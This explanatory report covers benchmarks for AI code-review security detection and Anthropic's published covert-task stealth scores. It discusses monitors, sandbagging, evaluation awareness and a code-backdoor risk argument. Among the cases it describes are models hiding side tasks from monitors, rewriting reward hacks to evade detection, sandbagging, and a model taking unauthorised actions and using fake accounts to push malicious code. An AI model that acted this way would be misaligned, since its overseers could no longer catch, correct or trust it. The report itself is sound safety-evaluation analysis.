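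A reviewer's strength also depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and directs its work. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 55.8% to 47.5% in OpenAI's Codex Security harness, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Opus 5.5's detection rate rose from 73.8% to 81.5% in Anthropic's Defending Code harness, on the 260 cases it completed. With that harness, Opus 5.5 averaged 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, and the median cost of a review rose from $0.35 to $3.65. A description of a stealth test that identifies only the reviewing model therefore omits much of what determines the result.

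### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), like ASMR-Bench, scores a reviewer's verdict separately from its diagnosis, which is its explanation of what is wrong. In one example from a real project, a pull request let users resume a saved run by supplying its identifier, but the code never checked that the run belonged to the user's own project, so one customer could reach another's data. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the client-side code displayed a secret. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left other customers' data exposed.

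The benchmark MALPR-BENCH contains 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless ones from 44 repositories. The researchers who built it call the vulnerable ones malicious because they assume that anyone submitting a pull request could be hostile, but few of the flaws came from anyone trying to do harm. They recovered 33 from project histories, where an earlier fix had been incomplete, and made 44 by reversing or omitting part of a published security fix. The other 12 were previously unknown vulnerabilities that they had found in production software using their own reviewer, PRGuard.

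Before grading, the researchers write down which vulnerability the reviewer should identify, which descriptions of it are acceptable and what evidence in the code would establish it. They then score whether the reviewer blocked the change, whether it identified the vulnerability and whether it cited the right evidence. Two models grade the diagnoses without knowing which reviewer wrote them, and people settle disagreements.

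The direct comparison covers 31 cases, with PRGuard running on a DeepSeek model:

| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 discovered by PRGuard | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

CodeRabbit's detection rate is 77% if every block counts as a detection, but a third of its blocks were for the wrong reason, and excluding those lowers the rate to 52%.

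Chen and colleagues emphasise that PRGuard identified 1.38 times as many vulnerabilities as CodeRabbit, but this advantage comes entirely from the 12 cases that PRGuard had discovered. It had used GPT-5.5 to discover them, but any version of PRGuard might do well on flaws chosen because PRGuard could find them. On the other 19 cases, the two reviewers identified the same number of vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit did better by the strictest measure, with 12 blocks that had both the right diagnosis and the right evidence, compared with PRGuard's 9. Six of CodeRabbit's eight blocks for the wrong reason also come from the 12 selected cases, so correct verdicts with wrong diagnoses do occur but may usually be less common than the overall results suggest.

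MALPR-BENCH also provides false alarm figures, because each harmless pull request contains the complete fix for a vulnerable one. The table covers 63 vulnerable cases that PRGuard had not discovered and that were not used to develop it.

| PRGuard's model | Vulnerable changes blocked | Vulnerability identified | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 (68%) | 54 of 63 (86%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
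| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 (78%) | 52 of 63 (83%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

The DeepSeek version was tested on only 50 harmless changes, so its false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. If the rate were 8% and one pull request in a thousand were vulnerable, only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six harmless changes it reviewed, but six is too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 39%.

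A reviewer can also identify a vulnerability correctly without blocking the change, as PRGuard did in at least 11 cases with GPT-5.5. Its identifications were also more consistent than its blocking decisions. When 44 reviews were repeated, the decision to block changed in 8 cases with GPT-5.5 and 11 with DeepSeek, while identification changed in only 2 and 3, respectively. A test that counts only blocks may therefore miss some vulnerabilities the reviewer found and give a noisier score.

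CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, had relevant standard rules for 21 of the 31 comparison cases and identified none of the vulnerabilities. A commercial Codex agent that could search the whole repository reviewed seven vulnerable changes twice each. It blocked the change in 10 of the 14 runs but identified only three of the seven vulnerabilities.

False alarm rates can vary much more than detection rates among reviewing models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs written as code. Eleven accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The twelfth, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Three of the models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when Mahmud had them reason step by step and explain themselves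 before giving a verdict, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs.

### One company's own vulnerabilities

A reviewer's performance on public vulnerabilities may be a poor guide to its performance on a company's private code, which has its own libraries and access rules. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) therefore tested reviewers on confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where both authors work. Outside researchers reported some of these for a reward, security firms found others in simulated attacks, and Airbnb's engineers found the rest.

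In one of two tests, the agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced a vulnerability. In the other, it searched the repository as it stood just before the fix. The agent reviewing pull requests received the same instructions as Airbnb's working review system. A judging model, GPT-5.5, then decided whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially reduced the known problem. The table gives detection rates with 95% intervals.

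| Model | 40 pull requests | 49 repository searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

All three models are older than the best ones in SecPRBench. The intervals are wide, and of the differences the researchers tested, only the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5's rate on pull requests rose to 57.5% after an automated attempt to improve the instructions, but that is only two more vulnerabilities and could be chance.

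Part of the difference between the two tests comes from how thoroughly the agents searched. For pull requests, the instructions told them to prefer missing a theoretical problem to bothering developers with noise, and Opus 4.7 returned an empty report for 12 of the 40 without opening any files. For repository searches, the instructions required a systematic audit, and every model used roughly two to three times as many tool calls. Evaluators who put effort into elicitation for the model under test should therefore do the same for the reviewer. Otherwise, they may credit that model with skill at hiding vulnerabilities that the reviewer missed because it barely searched. To estimate what would happen in real use, however, they should give the reviewer its everyday instructions.

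Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri report no false alarm rate. Their records contain only vulnerabilities that people had already found, so a finding that matches no record could still be a real problem. In the repository searches where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known vulnerability, it averaged five findings, many of which may have been genuine. But automated searches of whole projects can also produce large numbers of false warnings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 6,442 warnings that traditional and language-model-based tools produced for 24 open-source projects or modules, and classified the causes of 5,896 false positives.

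### Where the correct answers come from

Each of these tests needs ground truth, the answers that evaluators treat as correct. Evaluators can start with a later fix, which shows that the old code was wrong and roughly where. To test review before merging, they must also work out which change introduced the flaw. Traditional tools find the last edit to the lines that the fix changed, which can give the wrong answer if somebody moved the code after the flaw was introduced.

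*VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools that trace a vulnerability to the change that introduced it. Their F1 scores on a set of real vulnerabilities were 0.33 and 0.40. For one vulnerability introduced in 2016, both tools identified a 2018 change that had moved the vulnerable code to a new file. When a person and an AI agent independently traced 100 vulnerabilities, they identified the same change for 71. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports that agents improved on older tools, raising the F1 score on a set of Linux bugs from 0.64 to 0.81, which still leaves many errors.

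Chen and colleagues created many of their cases by reversing a fix, which requires no tracing. But the resulting pull requests never existed in the projects and may be unusually easy to review. Both versions of PRGuard identified all 37 vulnerabilities made by directly reversing part of a fix, but of the 19 taken from project histories, one version identified 14 and the other 12. Mahmud found a similar difference in hardware, where reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones on the same 42 designs.

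A test that relies on fixes also leaves out flaws that the project caught in review, which removes some easy cases, and flaws that nobody has discovered, which removes some of the hardest. The combined effect on the detection rate is unknown.

Replaying a test gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues ran an input that triggers the vulnerability on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair, and required the failure to occur only in the second version. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 of their 265 cases. Khan and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on code review and identify the limited use of tests that run the code as one of the field's main gaps.

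Such a test can still miss a real flaw. In one Firefox case, a vulnerability depended on the timing of two operations, and the test ran the relevant code without triggering an error, so people had to confirm the flaw from the source. A test can also report a fault that does not exist. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty designs that behaved the same as the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Reviewers had often accepted these designs, so they made up half of the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

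People judge the cases that tests cannot settle, such as the other 48 in SecPRBench, but they make mistakes even about their own projects. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) used 79 bugs for which developers had named the change that caused the problem. On 22 of these, an AI agent's answer differed from the developers' in at least one of three attempts. The researchers inspected all 22 and concluded that the agent was wrong in 6, the developers were wrong in 7, and the other 9 were ambiguous or incomplete. In four of the ambiguous cases, one change had introduced a dormant fault and a later one had triggered it.

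After the researchers corrected or removed the doubtful cases, the agent's F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.94, although its answers had not changed. They inspected only the cases where the agent and the developers disagreed, so any error that both made would remain.

Even with a reliable answer, a judge must decide whether a reviewer's free-text finding matches it. Yang and colleagues used Opus 5.5 as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of a second model on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings, and when the researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand, they sided with Opus 5.5 in 21. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers being tested, but using its verdicts instead of the second model's changed its own results in only seven cases, four for the better and three for the worse. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also used one of the tested reviewers as the judge, but they did not measure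 whether it favoured its own findings or check it against human judgements on a large scale.

### From accidental flaws to deliberate ones

None of the three studies measures how well reviewers catch sabotage. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that future work use deliberately insecure pull requests, with flaws that security engineers write and never merge. Evaluators would then know which change introduced each flaw and would not have to trace it.

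The existing results still count against relying on automated review alone. A reviewer that misses a quarter of accidental vulnerabilities would presumably miss many identical ones written on purpose. But the miss rate for accidents can't be used to estimate the rate for sabotage, because a capable saboteur would target the kinds of flaws the reviewer tends to miss, and a clumsy one might write flaws that are easier to find than ordinary mistakes. In ASMR-Bench, auditors located model-made flaws more often than human-made ones. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that the way a change is described can bias model reviewers.

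When a reviewer rejects a sabotaged change, it matters whether they found the harmful flaw, because review usually takes several rounds. If they blocked the change over an unrelated problem, the author can fix that problem and resubmit the change with the harmful flaw still in it, and the reviewer may have no further objection.

A stealth test that counts every flag as a detection would record the first round as a success for the reviewer. Counting this way matters little in covert-task tests where the monitor flags only 1 to 5% of honest runs, because few sabotaged runs would be flagged by chance. It could matter a great deal in code review. Opus 5.5 reported at least one finding on 98% of the vulnerable changes in SecPRBench but correctly explained only 74% of the vulnerabilities. If a saboteur had written those changes, its stealth success rate would be 2% if any finding counted as detection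 and 26% if the reviewer had to identify the flaw.

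## What developers have reported, and how far to trust it

Anthropic has published covert-task scores for several of its models since 2025. The monitor and the prompts have changed over that time, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a stealthier model. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may score low if it hides its work badly, if the evaluators prompted it poorly, or if it held back.

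### The published scores

The table lists Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results up to September 2026.

| Model and date | Monitor | Setting | Stealth success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning visible | 0% |
| Opus 4, 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | No extended thinking | 17% |
| Opus 4, 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hidden scratchpad | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unnamed in the risk report | Reasoning visible | 18% |
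| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unnamed in the risk report | No extended thinking | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Based on Opus 4.6 | Reasoning visible | 0–3% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Based on Opus 4.6 | Reasoning visible | 4–5% |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Predecessor of the September monitor | Reasoning visible | Near 0% |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Predecessor of the September monitor | Reasoning visible, optimised prompt | 9.2% |
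| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Predecessor of the September monitor | Reasoning hidden | 14.4% |
| Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Predecessor of the September monitor | Reasoning hidden | 15.5% |
| Mythos Preview, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Reasoning visible, best prompt | 16–17% |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Reasoning visible, best prompt | 16–17% |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Reasoning hidden, best prompt | About 25% |

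Opus 4.6's result fell from 18% in February to at most 3% in April. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the test, as with Mythos Preview's rise between April and September.

Models with similar scores can also differ in ability. With their reasoning hidden, Opus 4 scored 26% in 2025 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 25% in 2026. But Opus 4 only had to get past Sonnet 3.7, while Mythos 5.1 had to get past Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. Mythos 5.1 is therefore probably much better at hiding side tasks.

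Comparing models within one round of tests avoids most of this problem. In April, Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview with reasoning hidden. In September, Mythos 5.1 matched Mythos Preview with reasoning visible, and both did better than every other model in the comparison. Stealth has therefore not risen steadily with general ability, since Anthropic's most capable model in September was no stealthier on SHADE-Arena than the one it had released in April.

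The results on LinuxArena look more like progress. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13% of attempts with extended thinking and about 22% without it, again with Opus 4.8 as the monitor and the reasoning visible. Anthropic describes these as the highest rates of any model it had released, which would mean that Opus 5, its July model, scored lower. In July, Anthropic had cited Opus 5's observed covert capabilities in its assessment of alignment risk.

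A newer model, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Its system card has a section on evasive abilities, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

All the scores in the table are for Anthropic's models, so they cannot show whether Claude is stealthier than other companies' models. Google DeepMind's Gram scenarios measured what Gemini does without being asked. The results described earlier for OpenAI's GPT-5 on covert tasks came from METR, which used different tasks and monitors.

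### Two scores for Opus 4.6

In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6's 18% as an increase over recent models. It also quoted the model's system card, which says Opus 4.6 is significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and calls this concerning.

Two months later, the same model scored between 0 and 3%, according to *Covert Capabilities*, an online summary of the April system card. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, which reports that success on runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% in previous models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview.

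One reason for the drop is that by April Anthropic had upgraded to a better monitor, based on Opus 4.6, that reasons before giving its verdict (see the companion page *SHADE-Arena*). The other is that the February score was probably too high, because the runs had methodological problems that Anthropic disclosed to METR.

If the drop came mostly from the upgraded monitor, the February score was roughly right for its time, and upgrading a monitor can make a model several times easier to catch. If it came mostly from correcting the flawed runs, the claim that Opus 4.6 was much stealthier than its predecessors has lost most of its support. Scoring corrected runs with the old monitor would separate the two effects.

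The February error made the model look more dangerous than it was. A similar error that made a model look safer would be harder to notice, because people have less reason to look for mistakes in a reassuring score.

### How much the prompt matters

Anthropic has acknowledged weak elicitation from the start. In 2025, it wrote that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of Opus 4 and that better prompts could plausibly raise the score noticeably. It had made a moderate effort, including some small-scale fine-tuning (additional training for the task), which did not help. It added that light fine-tuning on similar tasks had brought no practically significant improvement in slightly earlier models. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4 was bad at deception on both the test and the model's frequent, visible errors in ordinary complex work.

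Anthropic made a similar effort with Opus 4.6. It tried several prompts but did no targeted fine-tuning, and it acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other circumstances.

In April, Anthropic also optimised the prompts for Mythos Preview and found no significant improvement on SHADE-Arena. This was partly why it was reasonably confident that the low score was not specific to one prompt. By September, after an automated search for better prompts, the same model scored three to four times as high, even against a newer monitor. The April result therefore showed only that Anthropic had not yet found a much better prompt.

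Anthropic reports that the optimised prompts from the September search also markedly raised stealth success rates on LinuxArena for every model except Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero with all of them. The increase was largest for Mythos 5.1 and smallest for Opus 4.8. Scores obtained with an ordinary prompt can therefore understate some models' ability much more than others', so comparisons are less reliable without optimised prompts, even within one round.

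The optimised scores are not an upper limit, since another search might find a better prompt. But they may overstate what a model with its own hidden goal would manage alone, because an optimised prompt gives guidance that such a model would have to work out for itself.

The standard test may also be too hard, because the model has to hide instructions that are in its prompt. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of both SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench, noting that it may make the model more likely to leak the instructions. A model whose goal came from its training would have no such text to repeat.

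Unlike in real work, the model also gets no feedback from the monitor. An experiment on a different kind of monitoring suggests how much feedback could matter. During training, Anthropic uses a monitor to look for reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of hacks that this monitor reliably detected, to make them less detectable. With one attempt at each, the model lowered detection rates by 1 to 60%, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. When it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe.

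Anthropic considers the second arrangement unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against this monitor. But the arrangement is more realistic for code review, where authors normally see the reviewer's comments before they revise. A score from a single attempt without feedback could therefore understate how often a persistent author would get a disguised flaw through.

### Related skills

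Anthropic has also tested some of the skills that sabotage would require. In one test, it gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and then another model tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models kept the password reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview did about as badly as the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview had done better than Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena in April, so resisting questions and working unnoticed appear to be partly separate skills.

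Another test measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models answered difficult academic questions while following a simple instruction about their reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain word. Mythos 5.1 did better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. These two models also had the highest SHADE-Arena scores in September, which makes it less likely that those scores merely reflect the choice of tasks. Anthropic treats the result on the reasoning test as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1's reasoning is harder to monitor.

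A model might also sabotage work so rarely that a test before release would miss it, and the usual covert-task score does not measure the ability to act this rarely. In 2025, Opus 4 did extremely poorly on a test of this ability under the conditions most like real use. Anthropic had no confidence in the results for Opus 4.6 because it considered its elicitation inadequate.

In September, Anthropic ran a simpler version in which models had to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for choosing, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting, although the instruction called for about 40 times. The other models tested also failed. With such help, Mythos 5.1 took the action, but less often than instructed. Anthropic notes that a model that acts even more rarely than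 it intends is harder to catch in a test of fixed size, so this error is not reassuring in itself.

### Whether a model might be holding back

A model that wanted to seem harmless could fail the side task on purpose or hide it clumsily.

Anthropic considered this very unlikely for Opus 4. Because the monitor could read the model's reasoning, the model would have had to conclude, without writing it down, that it was being tested and should discuss its side task openly. It would also have had to hide its motive in all its other monitored work. Anthropic did not believe that such an unreliable model could do this consistently.

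The argument is weaker for newer models. Mythos 5.1's SHADE-Arena score is almost the same whether extended thinking is off, low or at maximum, so the model can do these tasks with very little written reasoning. This makes the absence of plans to sandbag from its reasoning less reassuring, though it does not show that the model could make such plans without writing anything down.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview was sandbagging on SHADE-Arena by covertly refusing harmful tasks. It trained a variant of the model to comply with harmful requests and ran it on the same evaluation. If covert refusal had lowered the original model's score, the variant should have attempted more side tasks or succeeded more often, but it did neither. Anthropic concluded that refusal probably did not explain the low score, but that it could not rule out sandbagging for other reasons.

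A more general check would be to train a model by rewarding success until it stops holding back. Anthropic objects that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning would teach it to evade that monitor, so it would score higher than the original model could. This objection is sound if the aim is to measure the model Anthropic deploys, but it means the usual remedy for sandbagging is hard to apply here.

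The June experiment in which Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on records of undetected sabotage is a partial substitute. The model improved modestly, which is some evidence against it having a lot of hidden skill, although it also declined more side tasks after the training.

Anthropic also suggests training a model to have a hidden goal and then observing it in realistic work. The prompt would then contain no secret to leak and no instructions that reveal the test. The result would still depend on how closely the artificial goal resembled one that might arise by accident.

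Anthropic may also have unintentionally put training pressure on its models' reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Rewards based on visible reasoning can teach a model to leave out of its reasoning whatever lowers its score. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it changed the model's ability to keep secrets.

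In September, Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 500 records from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. The biological and chemical records came from a version of Mythos 5.1 that rarely refuses harmful requests. A grading model rated no record above 1 out of 10 for considering or performing sandbagging. However, the audit did not include covert-task tests, so it only indirectly supports the scores from those tests. The grader might also miss a model that underperformed believably.

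Tests with known cases suggest that this weakness is real. In one exercise, Anthropic had an automated auditor examine ten versions of an older model, each instructed to behave in a peculiar way. The auditor identified seven. One of the three it missed held back on research in a way that could pass for ordinary lack of ability.

Most models did better with better prompts, which is some evidence against determined sandbagging. A model deliberately hiding its ability would be unlikely to improve just because the prompt did. Still, a better prompt may overcome only part of a model's reluctance. Sonnet 5's near-zero score with every prompt is especially hard to interpret, because it could reflect inability, refusal or sandbagging.

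### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could probably tell that its covert-task tests were evaluations, which is unsurprising because the prompt tells the model to do something harmful while a monitor watches. Recognition matters less here than in a test of what a model does unasked, because the model has been told to do its best. The main risk to the score is that a model that recognizes the test could sandbag, deliberately performing badly so that evaluators underestimate it.

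Test recognition by models is a bigger problem for the separate evidence that they are not inclined to commit sabotage. In February, Anthropic called it the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more realistic by using the tools and instructions of its real coding product and by basing some on actual high-stakes use. It also suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this suppression. It considered these measures, together with observations from real use, adequate for Opus 4.6.

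Models' awareness of being tested has probably increased since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's audits of its models. An investigating model examined the audited model's internal activity, and a judging model then scored each record. The table gives the share of records in which the audited model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice.

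| Model | Share of audit records |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

One objection, from cheema, is that these figures do not show how the behaviour changed. A model that believes it is being tested could behave better or worse. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to believe that an environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. In others it silently recognised a test and behaved well. Counting how often a model mentions a test would miss the silent cases, and readers cannot correct the results just by knowing how often it recognises one.

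AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree on whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Repeating the same scenarios while suppressing the models' awareness of being evaluated would help settle this, provided the suppression changed nothing else about the models.

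Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

### The missing human baseline

How to interpret a score of 17% depends on whether skilled engineers would score 20% or 80% on the same tasks, and SHADE-Arena has no such comparison. Anthropic replied in February that the test could realistically have revealed worrying deceptive abilities and did not. But that conclusion requires some idea of what a worrying score would be.

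Anthropic argues that it would very probably catch a persistent saboteur with Opus 4.6's score. This argument doesn't require a human baseline, because it depends on how often the monitor catches the model.

The closest human comparison comes from ASMR-Bench, where auditors found Opus 4.6's flaws more often than those made by a person, which suggests that the person hid flaws better. But the comparison used research code and a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it cannot show how Mythos 5.1 compares with people on SHADE-Arena.

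Evaluators could create a human baseline by giving experienced engineers the same main and side tasks and having the same monitor judge their work. The engineers would need time to practise, since a rushed first attempt would understate their skill just as a poor prompt understates a model's. People leave no written reasoning for the monitor to read, so the fairest comparison would be with models whose reasoning is hidden from it. Evaluators would have to rescore the engineers' work whenever they changed the monitor, because a stronger monitor would catch more of the engineers too.

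## How the scores inform deployment safeguards

A stealth success rate measures one model against one monitor on one set of tasks. To decide how to use the model, a developer has to argue from that score to the harm the model could do in real work, given the company's actual safeguards. Anthropic published such an argument in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report describes eight "pathways", or ways the model's sabotage could set up a later catastrophe. In the pathway closest to code review, the model plants backdoors in Anthropic's own software.

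Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when it published the report, so the argument justified continuing to use the model.

### The code-backdoor pathway

In this scenario, people at Anthropic would struggle to notice the backdoors, but later AI models would find them easily and use them to compromise the company's systems. Anthropic thinks this would take only a few harmful actions, but they would be difficult. All large codebases contain accidental vulnerabilities, so a backdoor would have to make an attack much easier than it already was. It would also have to be easier for a later model to find than for people. If the later model could find it more easily only because it was far more capable than people, it would hardly need the backdoor.

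Anthropic gives three reasons for expecting no major harm and rates each as a "moderate" mitigating factor on a scale of weak, moderate and strong.

| Reason | Main evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of harmful goals | The alignment assessment found none, and the model planted no backdoors in tests that gave it the opportunity in important internal code | Moderate |
| Monitoring and review | Employees watch the model work, an automated monitor samples its coding sessions, and people and a model review pull requests | Moderate |
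| Other security measures | Anthropic limits and monitors network traffic to the internet and between its computing clusters | Moderate |

The stealth score has no row of its own, but it supports the first two reasons. If Opus 4.6 were good at hiding its intentions, both reasons would be weaker, because the alignment assessment might have missed its goals and reviewers might miss its backdoors. Suppose, for example, that each of the three reasons had a one in five chance of failing. All three would fail 0.8% of the time if they failed independently, but 4% of the time if the first two always failed together.

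People review pull requests before the code enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which hold most of the important code for developing and running models but only some research code. A Claude model, Opus 4.5 at the time, also looks for errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects, but it cannot block the change. The review also includes automated tests that check whether certain security rules still hold, such as a rule that two machines cannot exchange traffic. Anthropic considers review more reassuring for backdoors than for sabotaged research, because it reviews security-relevant code more consistently than early research code.

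The only detection rates reported are for the automated monitor of coding sessions, which caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks and 98 to 100% of two smaller sets. That monitor examined at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, along with the earlier actions in each sampled session. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full records. Anthropic did not test the second model or the whole process, so nobody knows how many real attacks would have reached the researcher.

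Employees also approve many of the model's commands before they run. Anthropic calls this check weak because nearly every command is harmless and people become less careful.

### Catching one attempt in five

Anthropic argues that catching "a relatively low percentage" of attempts is probably enough to prevent serious harm from backdoors. A handful of clear cases could lead it to remove the model from important work, retrain it or monitor it much more closely. It doesn't say what percentage it has in mind. If the detection rate is *d* and the model makes *n* independent attempts:

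chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

The average number of attempts that get through before the first one is caught is (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Detection rate | Caught at least once in 1 attempt | In 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | Average missed before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 4 |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 0.25 |

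Even a reviewer who catches only one attempt in five would probably expose a model that made ten. But on average, four backdoors would already be in the code when the reviewer first caught one. A backdoor does its harm when someone uses it, so Anthropic might have time to remove them first. Finding them would be hard, because the company's review had missed them. If a single backdoor is enough for a catastrophe, the first attempt matters most, and it has an 80% chance of passing review.

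The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the model uses the same method for all ten attempts, with a 25% chance of choosing one the reviewer catches 80% of the time and a 75% chance of choosing one the reviewer never catches. The average detection rate is still 20%, but the chance of catching at least one of the ten attempts falls from 89% to 25%.

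Real monitors can have blind spots like this. In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, a METR staff member tried ten kinds of attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. Five largely failed against the monitor then in use, and about seven and a half largely failed against an improved version. Both versions missed the most effective attack almost every time, so repeating it would not have made detection more likely.

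Anthropic replies that a model would probably not find such an attack, because it lacks information about the monitor's weaknesses and gets no feedback from failed attempts. When asked to guess the most important weaknesses, Mythos Preview did not name them. The monitor also caught 14 of 15 attacks that a model devised with varying amounts of information about the best human attack. But Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards depend significantly on secrecy. They would be less effective against a model if someone had deliberately seeded its training data with instructions for evading them.

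The argument also needs the model to try more than once. In April, Anthropic defended this assumption with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks each one independently with the same probability. To maximise its chance of attacking exactly once, it should set that probability to 1/*n*, which gives:

chance of exactly one attack = (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹

With many opportunities, the maximum chance that a model attacks exactly once approaches 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. Anthropic uses this to support its view that a model that attacks at all would probably attack several times.

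The calculation does not show that, because the 63% consists of a 37% chance of exactly one attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Among the cases with any attack, the model attacks only once 58% of the time. At a lower attack rate, that share would be even higher. Two or more attacks become more likely than one only when the model averages about 1.3 attacks or more. The 37% is still a useful ceiling on the chance of exactly one attack when there are many opportunities and the model's choice at each is independent of the others. The ceiling does not apply to a model that can keep track of its earlier attacks, because it could stop after one.

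### What METR accepted and doubted

METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage risk for two generations of models. In the pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and accepted the conclusions about all the risk pathways, including backdoors.

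METR's main doubt was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a harmful goal might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down, especially if training had discouraged incriminating thoughts. The model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would weaken the evidence that it had no harmful goals. METR still considered this unlikely to create much risk, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not caused such problems.

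METR (2026) reviewed the February text for Opus 4.6 and then a revised version from March. The revisions resolved two of the issues METR had called significant and six minor ones. METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low, and found the reasoning and information on the backdoor pathway sufficient. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment, but at least mostly agreed with every other claim it rated.

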